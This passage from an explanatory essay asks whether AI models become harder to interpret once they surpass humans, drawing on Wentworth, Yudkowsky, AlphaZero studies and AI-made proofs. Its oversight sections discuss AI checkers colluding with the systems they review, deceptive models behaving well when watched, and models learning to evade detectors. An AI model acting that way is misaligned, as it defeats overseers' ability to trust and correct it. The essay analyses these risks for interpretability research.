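The conclusion needs qualifying, partly because Pythia and Qwen2.5 also differ in their training data and methods, as Venkatesh acknowledges. The counts also may not be comparable, because switching off a shared component in Qwen2.5 1.5B disables all six heads that depend on it. If every removal worked this way, the six removals in the repetition task could have disabled up to 36 heads, more than the 22 disabled in the Pythia model of similar size. The table's gap for facts would remain after this correction, but for the smallest Qwen model, the paper gives the number of removals for facts as one in its table and eight in its text.

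More important for Olah's curve, a concentrated circuit isn't necessarily understandable. In the two larger Qwen models, the critical head was in the first layer both for recalling facts and for identifying recipients. Switching off all the heads in that layer cut factual accuracy by more than 90%. A component that two such different tasks depend on may do basic processing that every later step needs. If so, switching it off would reduce accuracy without showing how the model does either task.

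Venkatesh mentions an earlier study in which Lieberum and colleagues (2023) applied standard circuit methods to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. They found components with these methods but only partly understood what those components were doing.

### Models trained to be interpretable

The one study here with a clear rise is that of Madsen and colleagues, whose models make predictions partly through a library of human concepts. They insert a concept module between the main body of the network and its output. The module splits the score of each possible next word into a sum:

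score = known concepts + unknown concepts + remainder

The first term has a separate contribution for each concept in the library, so a person can see how much a concept such as "chemistry" or "sarcasm" raised a word's score. The second term contains regular patterns that are not in the library, and training keeps them separate from the known concepts.

The models trained with more compute recognised concepts more accurately, relied on them more, separated known from unknown concepts more cleanly, and had internal directions for concepts that matched the human labels more closely. Three of these four measurements improved so regularly that the researchers could predict the 8-billion-parameter model's values from those of the small models. They also trained ordinary models for comparison and found that the concept module did not add proportionally more training compute in larger models than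 in small ones. The module takes up 4% of the parameters at 8 billion and, the researchers estimate, would take up less than 1% in a frontier model.

This is good evidence that developers can build models whose use of human concepts improves with scale. It is much weaker evidence that ordinary models become clearer as they grow. These models are rewarded in training for recognising the library's concepts, and larger models usually do better at whatever their training rewards. An ordinary language model is not rewarded for this, and most of the four measurements are meaningless for a model without the module. A fairer test of Olah's idea would be to fit the same library to finished models of several sizes that were not trained on it, and check whether the larger ones match it better.

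Even in models built this way, only the last step is transparent. The sum shows that the model relied on a concept, but the network beneath the module, which holds most of the parameters, computes whether that concept is present. To find out why the model detected "sarcasm," an auditor would have to trace ordinary neurons and attention heads, as in any other language model.

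## The arguments over alien concepts in superhuman models

Madsen and colleagues' models stay readable only while human concepts are good enough for the predictions the models have to make. The falling side of Olah's curve depends on an argument that human concepts will not be good enough for models beyond a certain strength. Training rewards accurate predictions, whichever concepts produce them. People formed their concepts with brains of limited size, from the data that their senses, experience and instruments supplied. A model with more data and computing power should eventually reach concepts that predict better, and training will then favour those.

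History gives some support to the idea that superhuman models may use concepts people lack. For most of history, people had no concept of entropy or of inclusive genetic fitness (an organism's success at spreading its genes, including through relatives), although both are useful for making predictions. People are unlikely to have found every such concept already.

*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an essay on a University of Chicago website about existential risk, gives three reasons to expect concepts unlike ours:

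1. There may be many ways to divide up the world, and people's choices may reflect human needs and human brains.
2. Concepts that people lack may be more useful for some tasks.
3. The world's real structure may be very unlike human descriptions of it, so an accurate model would be too.

The usefulness and accuracy of concepts matter more as a model gets stronger, so they could explain why interpretability falls only after the peak. An arbitrary choice among equally good sets of concepts could not explain this, because it would make weak models as alien as strong ones.

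Limited computing power, however, favors human concepts. Quantum mechanics describes a cannonball more accurately than classical mechanics does, but the calculation is so much longer that a model with limited resources would do better with the classical concepts humans use. This advantage shrinks as models gain computing power. Some advanced concepts also shorten calculations by showing that an unfamiliar problem is equivalent to a familiar one.

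The essay predicts that interpretability will fall for some kinds of concept and not others. Once a model picks out dogs by the features people use, there may be no better way to predict what people will call a dog. Theoretical concepts are more likely to become alien, since physicists have replaced most of the ancient Greeks' ideas about matter while the concept of a dog has barely changed. Concepts invented for a single activity, such as a pawn in chess, are also more likely to become alien, because a strong model will encounter activities that people have never named. The same model could therefore be at peak interpretability in its concepts of animals and well past that peak in its concepts of physics.

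### How steep the fall would be

Olah guessed that AlphaGo Zero contains concepts that human players lack but could learn with effort. He said that even ordinary vision models seem to contain unfamiliar concepts until someone has studied them for a long time. He learned a lot about telling dog breeds apart, for example, by studying networks trained on ImageNet.

On this account, "alien" describes the gap between a concept and what the person inspecting the model already knows, and study can close that gap. Interpretability would then fall gradually rather than suddenly as models grow more capable. Researchers have since tried to teach people concepts from AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero.

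Even if people can learn a model's alien concepts, an auditor with a deadline may not have time to. Suppose a model uses 10,000 concepts that people lack, and each takes a person a week to learn. One person would need about 200 working years. Two hundred people could finish in a year, but each would understand only a small part of the model, and a dangerous plan might draw on concepts that different people had learned.

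### Yudkowsky's stronger claim

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has argued that an AI's concepts may be alien at every level of capability. MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), his list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, includes the claim that GPT-3's thoughts were very likely "incredibly alien" and would not translate well into human thinking even if people could see past the model's numbers. GPT-3 was far below human level at most tasks, so if he is right, there is no peak of the kind Olah describes, and the fall is steeper.

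John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, tried to work out what follows from it. Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, guessed that most of their disagreement comes from a single premise, whether AI systems will use roughly the concepts that people use. He then assumed that they won't, and traced the consequences in a deliberately simplified form:

- An AI could not reliably follow instructions, because it would have no faithful equivalent of the words in them.
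- An AI that cared about "humans" would care about its own version of the concept, and might replace people with something that fitted that version better.
- Interpretability would find only rough correlations between a model's activations and human concepts, and these would break down in new situations. Better tools would not fix this.
- The mismatch would get worse as the AI became more powerful.

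Wentworth said that if the premise were true, a 99% chance of doom would seem reasonable to him. He gave about a 10–20% chance that Yudkowsky is basically right about it.

Yudkowsky's reply in the comments was milder than his 2022 list. He would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in an AI, because electrons are part of the natural world that any good predictor has to model. He expected an AI's concepts about possible actions to differ more from human ones, and he expected the largest differences in what he called reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. "Easy to understand" is one example, because easiness is not a property of the environment and an AI that never experiences effort may have no such category. He also considered human values heavily reflective.

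The milder version fits the evidence better. For instance, people can recognise Claude 3.5 Haiku's features for smallness and for opposites. But those features are about the world and reveal little about reflective concepts.

One commenter argued that a model trained to predict people would need reflective concepts as well. Just as a teacher who knows the right answer can more easily predict students' mistakes, a model with a clear concept of people's values can better predict how they will fumble when they try to explain them. The argument is plausible for models that learn from human writing, but it concerns only whether the model has the concept. A model could represent human values accurately while pursuing something else. Yudkowsky guessed that he and Wentworth disagreed less about whether the concept is present than about whether current training methods can point an AI at any chosen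 goal.

### A predictor that reasons in quantum fields

When a reader asked how an AI could understand people without using human concepts, Wentworth gave the extreme example of a system that models the whole world with quantum field theory, the physics of particles and forces at the smallest scales. The system could predict what people will say and do, because people are made of quantum fields, but it would never use the concept of a person in its reasoning. To tell it to "improve this company", someone would have to define the company and what counts as an improvement in terms of those fields.

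Another commenter objected that to predict the next word of a philosopher's book, such a system must simulate the philosopher and also convert the simulated fields into English. Training would constantly test that conversion, so the system should become very good at it. People could then use the same ability to ask what the philosopher would think about a new question.

A defender of the example replied that training checks the conversion only where a real text exists. The system might have learned to track sound waves in the room where the philosopher spoke, or the memory of a computer that held the book. Either method gives the right words during training, but not the philosopher's opinion when there is no speech or book to predict. The objector thought developers would notice such a failure, because the system would do badly on text written after its training. But this test does not cover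 answers that nobody writes down, such as whether people would have approved of a plan that no one reviewed.

The objection gives a good reason to expect readable words at the output, but not readable steps before it, so fluent English is weak evidence of human concepts inside the model. Haiku provides better evidence because the features it shares most widely between languages are in its middle layers, far from the input and output words. At that stage, the imaginary predictor would have only fields.

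Wentworth was playing devil's advocate, and nobody in the discussion thought such a system practical. An exact quantum description of just 300 two-state particles generally takes 2³⁰⁰ numbers (about 2 × 10⁹⁰), more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Any real system has to discard nearly all the detail in the world, and whether its concepts resemble ours depends on what it keeps.

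### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Wentworth's own view is that the world largely settles which details are worth keeping. Wentworth (2021), in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, divided this idea into three claims:

- **Abstractability:** for most physical systems, a short summary contains everything that matters to things far away.
- **Human-compatibility:** these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language.
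- **Convergence:** many different kinds of mind learn approximately the same summaries.

The main physical argument is based on chaos. When balls bounce around in a box without losing energy, a tiny uncertainty about their starting positions grows with every collision, until an observer can say nothing useful about where any ball is. The number of balls, their total energy and the volume of the box don't change, so those are all that anyone can use to predict the box's behaviour much later. Any learner has to track these same few quantities to make such predictions, whatever its design.

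A few variables can also be enough to predict how a machine or an experiment will behave. A gear contains an enormous number of atoms, but its angle of rotation is enough to predict what the rest of the gearbox will do. Billions of things could conceivably affect the speed of a sled on a hill, yet Wentworth estimates that an experimenter who controls about a dozen of them will get consistent speeds.

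If all three claims held for every concept a model needs, Olah's curve would rise to a peak and stay there, because a stronger model would have no better concepts to move to. But the examples support abstractability much more than they support the other two claims. Very strong systems might also all converge on one set of concepts that differs from ours, as one commenter on Wentworth's 2024 post expects.

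#### A theorem about translation

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, proved when one agent's concept is guaranteed to be recoverable from another's. Suppose Alice and Bob both model two things, X₁ and X₂, such as the molecules in two distant parts of a gas that has settled to an even temperature. Alice's concept, A, is the temperature. It has to meet two conditions:

- **Mediation:** once Alice knows A, X₁ gives her no further information about X₂.
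- **Redundancy:** Alice could work out A from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone.

Bob can use any concept, B, that meets the mediation condition. If he and Alice make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, then B always determines A. In the exact case, the reasoning takes three steps:

1. Fix the value of B. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are now independent of each other.
2. By redundancy, the value of A calculated from X₁ always equals the value calculated from X₂.
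3. Two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies. So for each value of B, there is only one possible value of A.

Wentworth and Lorell also showed that no weaker conditions on A would give Alice this guarantee. Without redundancy, for instance, Bob could take the full details of X₁ as his concept, and that might not determine Alice's. With small errors, B still approximately determines A.

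This answers the worry that two minds could make the same predictions using unrelated concepts, but its value for interpreting superhuman models is limited in three ways.

The theorem guarantees translation in only one direction. If Alice is a person and Bob is an AI, the AI's concept contains the information in the human one. It may also contain much more, and nothing guarantees that people can understand the rest. An inspector could find temperature in such a model and still be unable to follow its reasoning. Translation works in both directions only if B also meets the redundancy condition.

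The agents also have to make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and an AI that knows more than people may not. A chemist who knows that water is H₂O predicts some experiments differently from someone who doesn't, though both have a concept of water. *Condensation and Relevance* (2026) describes a related theory that starts with agents who agree on a few observations, such as scientific instrument readings, and needs further assumptions to show that they will also share abstract concepts.

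For many pairs of things, no concept meets both conditions, even approximately. The theorem doesn't show how many of the concepts that matter to an auditor meet them.

#### Finer concepts and new ones

How good a summary is also depends on what someone wants to predict. A gear's angle is enough to predict how the gearbox will move this afternoon, but predicting which tooth will crack next year requires knowing the pattern of tiny flaws in the metal. A stronger learner can measure and use those flaws, so it may keep finer summaries than people do, and this would not contradict the hypothesis.

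Wentworth accepts that concepts depend on data. He said in a later discussion that people who have never seen snow probably have no concept of it, but would recognise it as a distinct thing as soon as they saw it. He expects most of an AI's unfamiliar concepts to be like this, at least until its hardware is large enough for concepts that cannot fit in a human brain. His view is close to Olah's slope, but with a possible sharp drop in interpretability once hardware reaches that size.

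### Whether the territory fixes the concepts

Readers of Rohin Shah's interview summary had already argued over the same question in 2019 and 2020. Shah had predicted that models would learn human concepts first and better ones later. A critic replied that this treats concepts as points on a line, with human ones in the middle. If concepts can differ along many dimensions, a model could go from subhuman to superhuman without its concepts ever coming close to ours. At some point its concepts would have to be as useful as human ones, but they wouldn't have to be the same.

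The main answer was that the world mostly determines which concepts a mind forms. Trees are a recurring pattern on Earth, and even aliens would notice it if they paid attention. A third participant accepted this for trees but not for betrayal, which depends on how human minds work, and pointed out that most important human values do too. The reply was that an AI that has to deal with people will need a concept of betrayal, just as one that has to deal with Earth will need a concept of trees.

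The critic then pointed out that image classifiers had reached about human accuracy on ImageNet, yet made some mistakes that people would not, such as labelling a dark, shiny stone as a sea lion. If the world determined which concepts models learn, the critic argued, equally accurate systems should make similar mistakes. A defender answered that those classifiers were far below human level at other visual tasks. The defender said that their simple features, such as edge and curve detectors, resembled human ones, and that their strange high-level features were bad concepts that happened to be good enough for a narrow test.

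The critic proposed comparing the models' mistakes with those of small children. If strange concepts are merely undeveloped, children should make the same kinds of mistakes, and if they don't, there is more than one route to competence. Nobody in the exchange had the data. Cammarata's retrained InceptionV1 gives the defender some support, since a better design made the last layer's neurons readable, although the people who designed the comparison also judged the neurons.

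The critic also argues that if the world contained many patterns as useful as "tree" that human minds cannot grasp, people would not know about them. This point is harder to answer with any experiment on today's models, because the concepts people have found in AI models so far are necessarily ones that people could recognise.

Newer writing accepts that AI systems converge but disputes the reason. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) compares this convergence to the evolution of sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs, which had very different ancestors but came to look alike because they faced similar pressures. On this view, different pressures would not have produced the likeness, so a change in how developers design or train models could end the convergence. *An Ontology of Representations* (2026) argues that models are converging on the human-scale world as human instruments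 and theories record it, not on nature's own divisions.

Researchers at MIT reported that models' internal representations become more alike as the models grow more capable, but the measurements of this convergence are in question. According to EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026), a Swiss team examined what the similarity scores behind the finding meant and found a more complex picture.

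Under each of these rival accounts, today's language models, which learn from human text, should have mostly human concepts. The accounts differ on models that learn from something else, such as raw scientific measurements or long practice at a task. If models have human concepts because they learn from human data, interpretability could start to fall when a model's training changes, even if the model is no more capable than before.

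### An overseer with AI assistants

Hubinger responded to the predicted fall by suggesting that an amplified overseer, a person with AI assistants, might keep interpretability rising or hold it at a high level.

AI assistants would help most with the number of parts. One person would need 110 working years to look at every neuron in the largest Gemma 3 model, but thousands of AI agents could divide that work, and such agents already write neuron descriptions. Alien concepts make each part take more effort to understand. Assistants can help a person learn a concept faster, or they can understand it on the person's behalf and report a conclusion. Even with a teacher, the person still has a great deal to learn. A report avoids that, but the person has to trust it.

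Trusting the assistant is hard to justify when it is as strong as the model it inspects, because it may use the same alien concepts, and people would then have to interpret the assistant first. A weaker assistant is easier to check but may lack the concepts it is supposed to explain. Hubinger's reply therefore seems to require a chain of assistants, each slightly stronger than the one that checked it, in which every check is reliable.

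Yudkowsky doubts that people can play strong AI systems off against each other. MIRI gives the example of an AI that secretly wants to make staples and submits a design to a checker that secretly wants to make paperclips. Both gain if the checker approves the design and they divide the results, and people would see only the approval. Such a deal would require AI systems that can reason reliably about each other's code, and the example does not show that such systems would have such goals.

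The reply also depends on people being able to check an explanation they could not have produced. Sometimes this is easy. Finding the factors of 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can multiply 83 by 97 to confirm the answer. An explanation of a neuron can be partly like this, because a person can test whether it predicts the neuron's activity on new text without knowing how the assistant arrived at it.

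An explanation of what a model will do in untested situations, however, can pass every available check and still be wrong, as with the quantum predictor. An assistant with better concepts than ours might also give answers that make people feel they understand when they don't. Yudkowsky warns that if developers penalise a model during training whenever a detector finds bad thoughts, they select partly for better thoughts and partly for bad ones that the detector misses.

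*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* concludes that alien concepts would probably prevent people from using transparency tools directly to trace a model's decisions. They might matter less for automated methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge. But a translator that has worked for months could fail suddenly when the model develops a new set of concepts.

With amplified overseers, the curve could stay level, but it would then measure how well people and their assistants understand a model together, rather than how well people understand it alone. It could stay high even as the people's share of that understanding shrinks. That may be acceptable to a scientist who wants to use a model's discoveries, but an auditor has to know whether the assistants' reports are truthful.

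### Checking what an advanced system wants

This matters most to auditors who need to know a system's goals. *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that interpretability has to mature before models become overwhelmingly powerful. Behaviour alone cannot settle whether a model is deceptive, since a deceptive model would behave well under observation. Amodei compared relying on behaviour to asking people whether they are terrorists.

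Amodei described a race between interpretability and AI capability. He would bet strongly that an "MRI for AI", a scan with a high chance of finding problems such as a tendency to deceive or to seek power, would exist within five to ten years. But he thought that systems equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. Its researchers had found about 30 million features in a medium-sized model, though Amodei thought that even a small one might contain a billion concepts or more.

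If the curve stays level, the race depends mainly on labour and time. A scan that works on one generation of models should work on the next with more computing power, and each year of research brings the goal closer. Amodei proposed export controls on chips to gain a lead of one or two years, part of which would go to interpretability research. Tools finished in that time would remain useful if the curve is level.

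If the inverted-U hypothesis is right, models past the peak become harder to interpret as they improve. A scan that researchers validated on models near the peak could miss the concepts that matter in a stronger model, and a clean result would not show whether it had. More time would help only if developers kept models near the peak while interpretability tools caught up. Developers would then need to verify a system at that level well enough to trust it to help check its successors.

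Average interpretability may also be the wrong measure, because it could stay level for almost everything a model knows and still fall for the model's goals. Yudkowsky argues that reality corrects a model's beliefs but not its goals. A false belief leads to wrong predictions, which training penalises, but a goal that matches the intended one in every training example and differs only elsewhere causes no errors to correct. The pressure that might give models human-like concepts of electrons and trees therefore doesn't give them human-like goals, and the concepts in which a model represents its goals may be among the reflective ones that he expects to differ most from ours. To find out whether goals do become harder to interpret, researchers would have to plant known goals in increasingly capable models and measure how often auditors recover them.

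## What superhuman systems have shown so far

Olah's curve falls once models surpass people, so only systems that have already done so can test that part of it. The best-studied is DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, and reliably beat top human players. Any human concepts found inside it therefore can't have come from human examples.

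AlphaZero combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who will win, with a search program that uses the network to explore possible continuations. Together they play at a superhuman level.

### Human concepts in AlphaZero

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for more than 100 human chess concepts in the network alone. Some are simple, such as whether a player is in check. Others are judgements, such as how safe a king is. For these the researchers borrowed formulas from Stockfish 8, a chess program whose programmers wrote its rules for judging positions by hand. The method had four steps:

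1. They took positions from 100,000 recorded human games and calculated the value of each concept in each position.
2. They ran the positions through the network and recorded the 16,384 numbers that each of its 20 main layers produces.
3. For each concept and layer, they trained a probe, which is a weighted sum of those numbers that predicts the concept's value. A penalty on the weights made the probe rely on few of the numbers.
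4. They tested the probe on new positions. For concepts with a range of values, a score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average.

They repeated these steps on copies of the network from many points in a million steps of training.

The probes had difficulty recovering many concepts until about 32,000 training steps, when their scores began to rise rapidly. By 64,000 steps, they could predict Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position with a score above 0.75. The network's relative values for pawns, knights and queens settled close to those beginners learn. In a second training run, from a different random start, the network developed the concepts in much the same way.

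Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion who worked on the study, compared games between successive versions of the network and described the improvements in ordinary chess terms. For example, the network first learned what the pieces are worth and later learned which attacks on a king would succeed. In chess, at least, a system trained without human data arrived at many human concepts, as the natural abstraction hypothesis would predict.

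#### Concepts that became harder to find

Two of Stockfish's concepts followed a path more like the inverted U. In the 2022 version of their study, McGrath and colleagues report that AlphaZero's network matched Stockfish's measure of threats more closely as AlphaZero improved, then less closely. Stockfish's material score, which values each side's pieces and adjusts for the position, also became harder to recover from the later layers after about 100,000 training steps.

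The difference in piece counts became easier to recover with training, and easier still in deeper layers. The network therefore still represented who had more pieces, although it matched Stockfish's valuation of them less closely, so the weaker match is not evidence that alien concepts had replaced human ones. The probes recovered threats best in an early layer of the fully trained network. McGrath and colleagues suggest that later layers may use this information and then discard it, or may store it in a form that a weighted sum can't recover.

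A chess player can understand why the probe made its largest errors in predicting Stockfish's overall score. In 12 of the positions with the largest errors, the prediction was too favourable to White, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can leave out such captures because its search always follows a sequence of exchanges to the end. AlphaZero's search may stop partway through a sequence, so its network has to account for the moves that would follow.

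The plots also don't show whether either decline began when AlphaZero overtook people, because they track training steps rather than playing strength. The network was still improving quickly at 64,000 steps, and the version at 128,000 steps beat that version by a margin worth roughly 120 to 150 points on Elo, the chess rating scale. What counts as human level is ambiguous here, because the probes examined the network without the search AlphaZero uses when it plays.

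Probes, like Network Dissection's labels, can find only concepts that people have already defined, so a network could score well on every probe and still contain thousands of concepts that people haven't defined.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched for those other concepts. They started with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. The choice of move in these positions probably depends on something the program learned late in training.

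For each position, AlphaZero's search produces a preferred line of play and several inferior ones. The researchers assumed that a concept explains the preference, and that the network represents it as a direction, **v**. They then looked for the **v** with the smallest total weight that satisfies

**v** · **z**(preferred line) ≥ **v** · **z**(inferior line)

at every step, where **z** is the list of the network's activations after that move. For a plan that works by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece, the inequality points the other way.

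This procedure finds a direction for almost any position, but some of these directions represent familiar concepts or apply to only one position. Schut and colleagues therefore used two filters to remove them.

To test whether a concept could be taught, the researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the final version in positions exemplifying the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. The concept passed if this training helped more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

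To test whether a concept was novel, the researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games through AlphaZero's network, and counted how many independent directions each set of activations spanned. In one late layer, AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 directions, about 5% more than the 7,857 spanned by human games. A concept counted as novel if, for every number of directions compared, those from AlphaZero's games reconstructed it better than the same number from human games.

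The teachability filter removed 97.6% of the candidates, and the novelty filter removed 27.1% of the rest. Fewer than 2% survived both.

The grandmasters Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave then tried to learn the surviving concepts. Each attempted some puzzles, studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for them, and then attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Each player saw three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each test.

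| Grandmaster | Puzzles per test | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 12 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 12 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 16 | 38% | 44% |

All four players improved, by between 6 and 42 percentage points. Their combined score rose from 13 to 24 correct answers out of 52, but the fourth player's gain was a single puzzle. The study had no comparison group that practised without AlphaZero's lines, and the new puzzles may have been easier than the old ones. However, the scores may understate what the players had learned, because they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another. In the 2025 version, Schut and colleagues say only that the results "suggest" an improvement.

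#### How alien the concepts were

The players' comments suggest that AlphaZero's play was novel mostly in how it combined familiar ideas. In one puzzle, it attacked with a bishop only to provoke a pawn move, then retreated. A grandmaster who had missed the idea called it clever and could explain why the pawn's new position mattered. In one continuation, the weakness this created allowed White to give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better. Players know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but if they had followed the usual principles, they would have avoided this combination.

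Schut and colleagues think that AlphaZero differs from human players mainly in its priorities. It puts less weight on material and more on space and active pieces, and it readily switches play between sides of the board. This looks like the gentle decline in interpretability that Olah guessed at for AlphaGo Zero.

One concept, which involved using extra space to make up for a missing pawn, did not transfer. The grandmaster who studied it found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before the lesson but not in another afterwards. The researchers suggest the concept may be inherently difficult or may need more examples.

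Learning to play a concept is also different from being able to state it. The grandmasters learned from examples, much as students learn from themed puzzles, and according to the 2025 version, the concepts are difficult to label without oversimplifying them. Learning from examples is enough for someone who wants to play better chess, but an auditor would need to say what a concept does and when it will affect the model's choices. The same lessons might also work less well in other fields, because few have experts as strong as these four players are in chess.

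#### What the filter hides

The researchers selected for teachable concepts, so their success can't show how many of AlphaZero's concepts are unteachable. The 97.6% that they removed isn't an estimate of the unteachable share either, because that figure depends on which earlier version served as the student, and the discarded directions include familiar concepts and patterns confined to one position.

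The student was also a neural network with the same design as its teacher, so it could easily learn a concept that no person could, and that concept would pass the filter. The filter could also reject a concept that a grandmaster would have grasped at once. The search covered only concepts that fit a single direction using few activations, and these are probably among the easier ones to explain.

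To estimate what share of AlphaZero's concepts can't be taught to people, researchers would have to pick concepts at random from those that affect its moves, try to teach them all, and count the failures. If they did this for several versions of AlphaZero, from below human level to far above it, they could plot the falling side of the curve for one game.

### Models that become less like people

Two other lines of research compare models with people directly. In both, the resemblance first grows and then shrinks as models improve.

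One example comes from vision. In the mid-2010s, Cadieu, Yamins and others found that deep networks built for object recognition were also good at predicting the responses of cells in the inferotemporal cortex, a region of the primate brain that helps to recognise objects. Linsley and colleagues reported in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (2023) that later networks became worse models of this region as they got better at recognising objects. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025) states the conclusion more broadly in its title. The rise and the fall come from studies about a decade apart, so they don't identify a precise turning point, or show that it lies at human-level accuracy.

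Reading times give a clearer turning point. People tend to slow down at words they don't expect, and a language model's predictions can measure how unexpected each word is. The measure is called surprisal:

surprisal = −log₂(probability of the word, given the words before it)

A word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, while a word with a probability of one in a thousand has about 10 bits. If the model's probabilities match a reader's expectations closely enough, surprisal should predict where the reader slows down.

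Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit…*, tested five GPT-Neo models and eight OPT models on two sets of reading times. Among these models, those that were better at predicting text were worse at predicting how long people spent reading each word. The larger models' predictions were too short for names and too long for words such as "might" and "although". Oh and Schuler suspected that the larger models had memorised sequences from their training text. A model trained on thousands of occurrences of a politician's full name gives the surname a probability close to 1, while many readers still pause at it.

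A follow-up, *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (2023), varied model size and the amount of training text separately. Most models of the sizes then in use predicted reading times best after about two billion tokens and less well with further training. The poorer fit was therefore due mainly to the amount of training text, although models also needed a certain size to capture human expectations.

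Two billion tokens is very little training by current standards, and a model at that stage is far below human level at most tasks. But it may already rival people at predicting the next word, which is what it is trained to do. If so, the turning point could still lie near human level on that task.

#### Unlike people but still understandable

Neither measure tracks interpretability, because a model can work in an inhuman way and still be easy to explain. The network that Nanda and colleagues decoded adds numbers with sines and cosines, which no person would do, yet they could write down its method in three lines. If Oh and Schuler are right, the language models that became less like human readers did so because they remember more text, which is also a simple explanation.

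A network's resemblance to the brain doesn't guarantee that we can understand it either. A network that perfectly predicted the activity of every cell in the visual cortex could be as hard to explain as the cortex itself, which neuroscientists don't yet fully understand.

The two measures are relevant to one step of Olah's argument, that models eventually replace human concepts with better ones. A peak in resemblance makes that step more plausible, but it doesn't show how much effort people would need to understand the model afterwards.

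### Proofs that computers can check before people understand them

Mathematics offers a different kind of evidence, because people can read what a superhuman system produces there. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had made with Claude, the company's model. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all the important zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers lie on a single line.

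Alpöge posted a four-page note but no paper (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*). The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions had run to more than 250,000 pages. Lean's community certified the proof the next day in an announcement expressing "full confidence", quoted in *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed* (Slashdot, 2026).

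Mathematicians therefore knew that the proof was right before they knew why it worked. Torres collects the first reactions. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected that distilling the ideas would take years. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, ranked three AI-assisted results from that day by how far people had "digested" them, and placed this one last because it existed only in Lean. On first look, he thought it drew on much of the Langlands program, a web of conjectures and theorems that connects number theory with other fields. Filippo Nuccio, a number theorist, saw most of the number theory of the last 50 years in it.

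If those impressions are right, people already know most of the concepts in the proof. The difficulty would come from the number of parts and how they fit together, as it largely did in AlphaZero's chess. The code could still contain new concepts, and nobody could have ruled that out within a few days.

#### How much the length means

At one minute per line, one person would need about 140 working years to read the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof. Its ideas aren't necessarily as hard to grasp as the full text is to read.

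The length of an AI-written proof can be a misleading sign of how well people understand the result. People have had a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem since the 1990s, and experts understand it. Yet Claude's Lean version runs to 13 million lines, as The Next Web reports in *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. Reviewing proofs is now slower than writing them. None of Claude's version can currently enter Lean's main library, because the library doesn't accept AI reviews and its human reviewers, who already have around 3,000 submissions waiting, are reluctant to take on AI-generated code.

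Twelve days after the Riemann proof, Anthropic released a very different result, on the invariant subspace problem. In a space with finitely many dimensions, every linear transformation with complex numbers maps at least one line through the origin into itself. *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) explains that this lets mathematicians break a transformation into simpler pieces. The problem is whether something similar always holds in an infinite-dimensional space with lengths and angles. An internal Claude model proved that it doesn't by constructing a counterexample.

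The paper is five pages long, as Antipov (2026) notes in *5 страниц против столетия исследований*. Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the argument and improved its presentation. An audit by Go Check Yourself (2026) found that the Lean version passed three independent proof checkers. People had failed to solve the problem for decades, but a specialist can read the solution in one sitting, so people can understand a result even when they had not managed to find it themselves.

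Other AI proofs are hard to read because they are badly written. In August, Alpöge announced that the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure, another question on which many mathematicians had failed, in a paper of nearly 100 pages written using Claude. Mohammed Abouzaid, a geometer at Stanford University, called it "so poorly written" in an interview with Quanta Magazine. People can fix bad writing, and Tao did similar work when he wrote *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) to explain another result found with Claude to other mathematicians. The conjecture concerns when equations built from polynomials can be reversed.

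AI can also help with the reading. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Torres reports that an expert had been reading the draft for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in the proof.

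#### The proof and the concepts behind it

These results show what the models wrote, but not what concepts they used to find it. The steps of a proof have to follow rules people laid down, so a model has to express even an idea no person has ever had in familiar terms. The five-page paper could have come from alien concepts, and the 17 million lines from ordinary ones. Human mathematicians also publish proofs without explaining much about how they found them.

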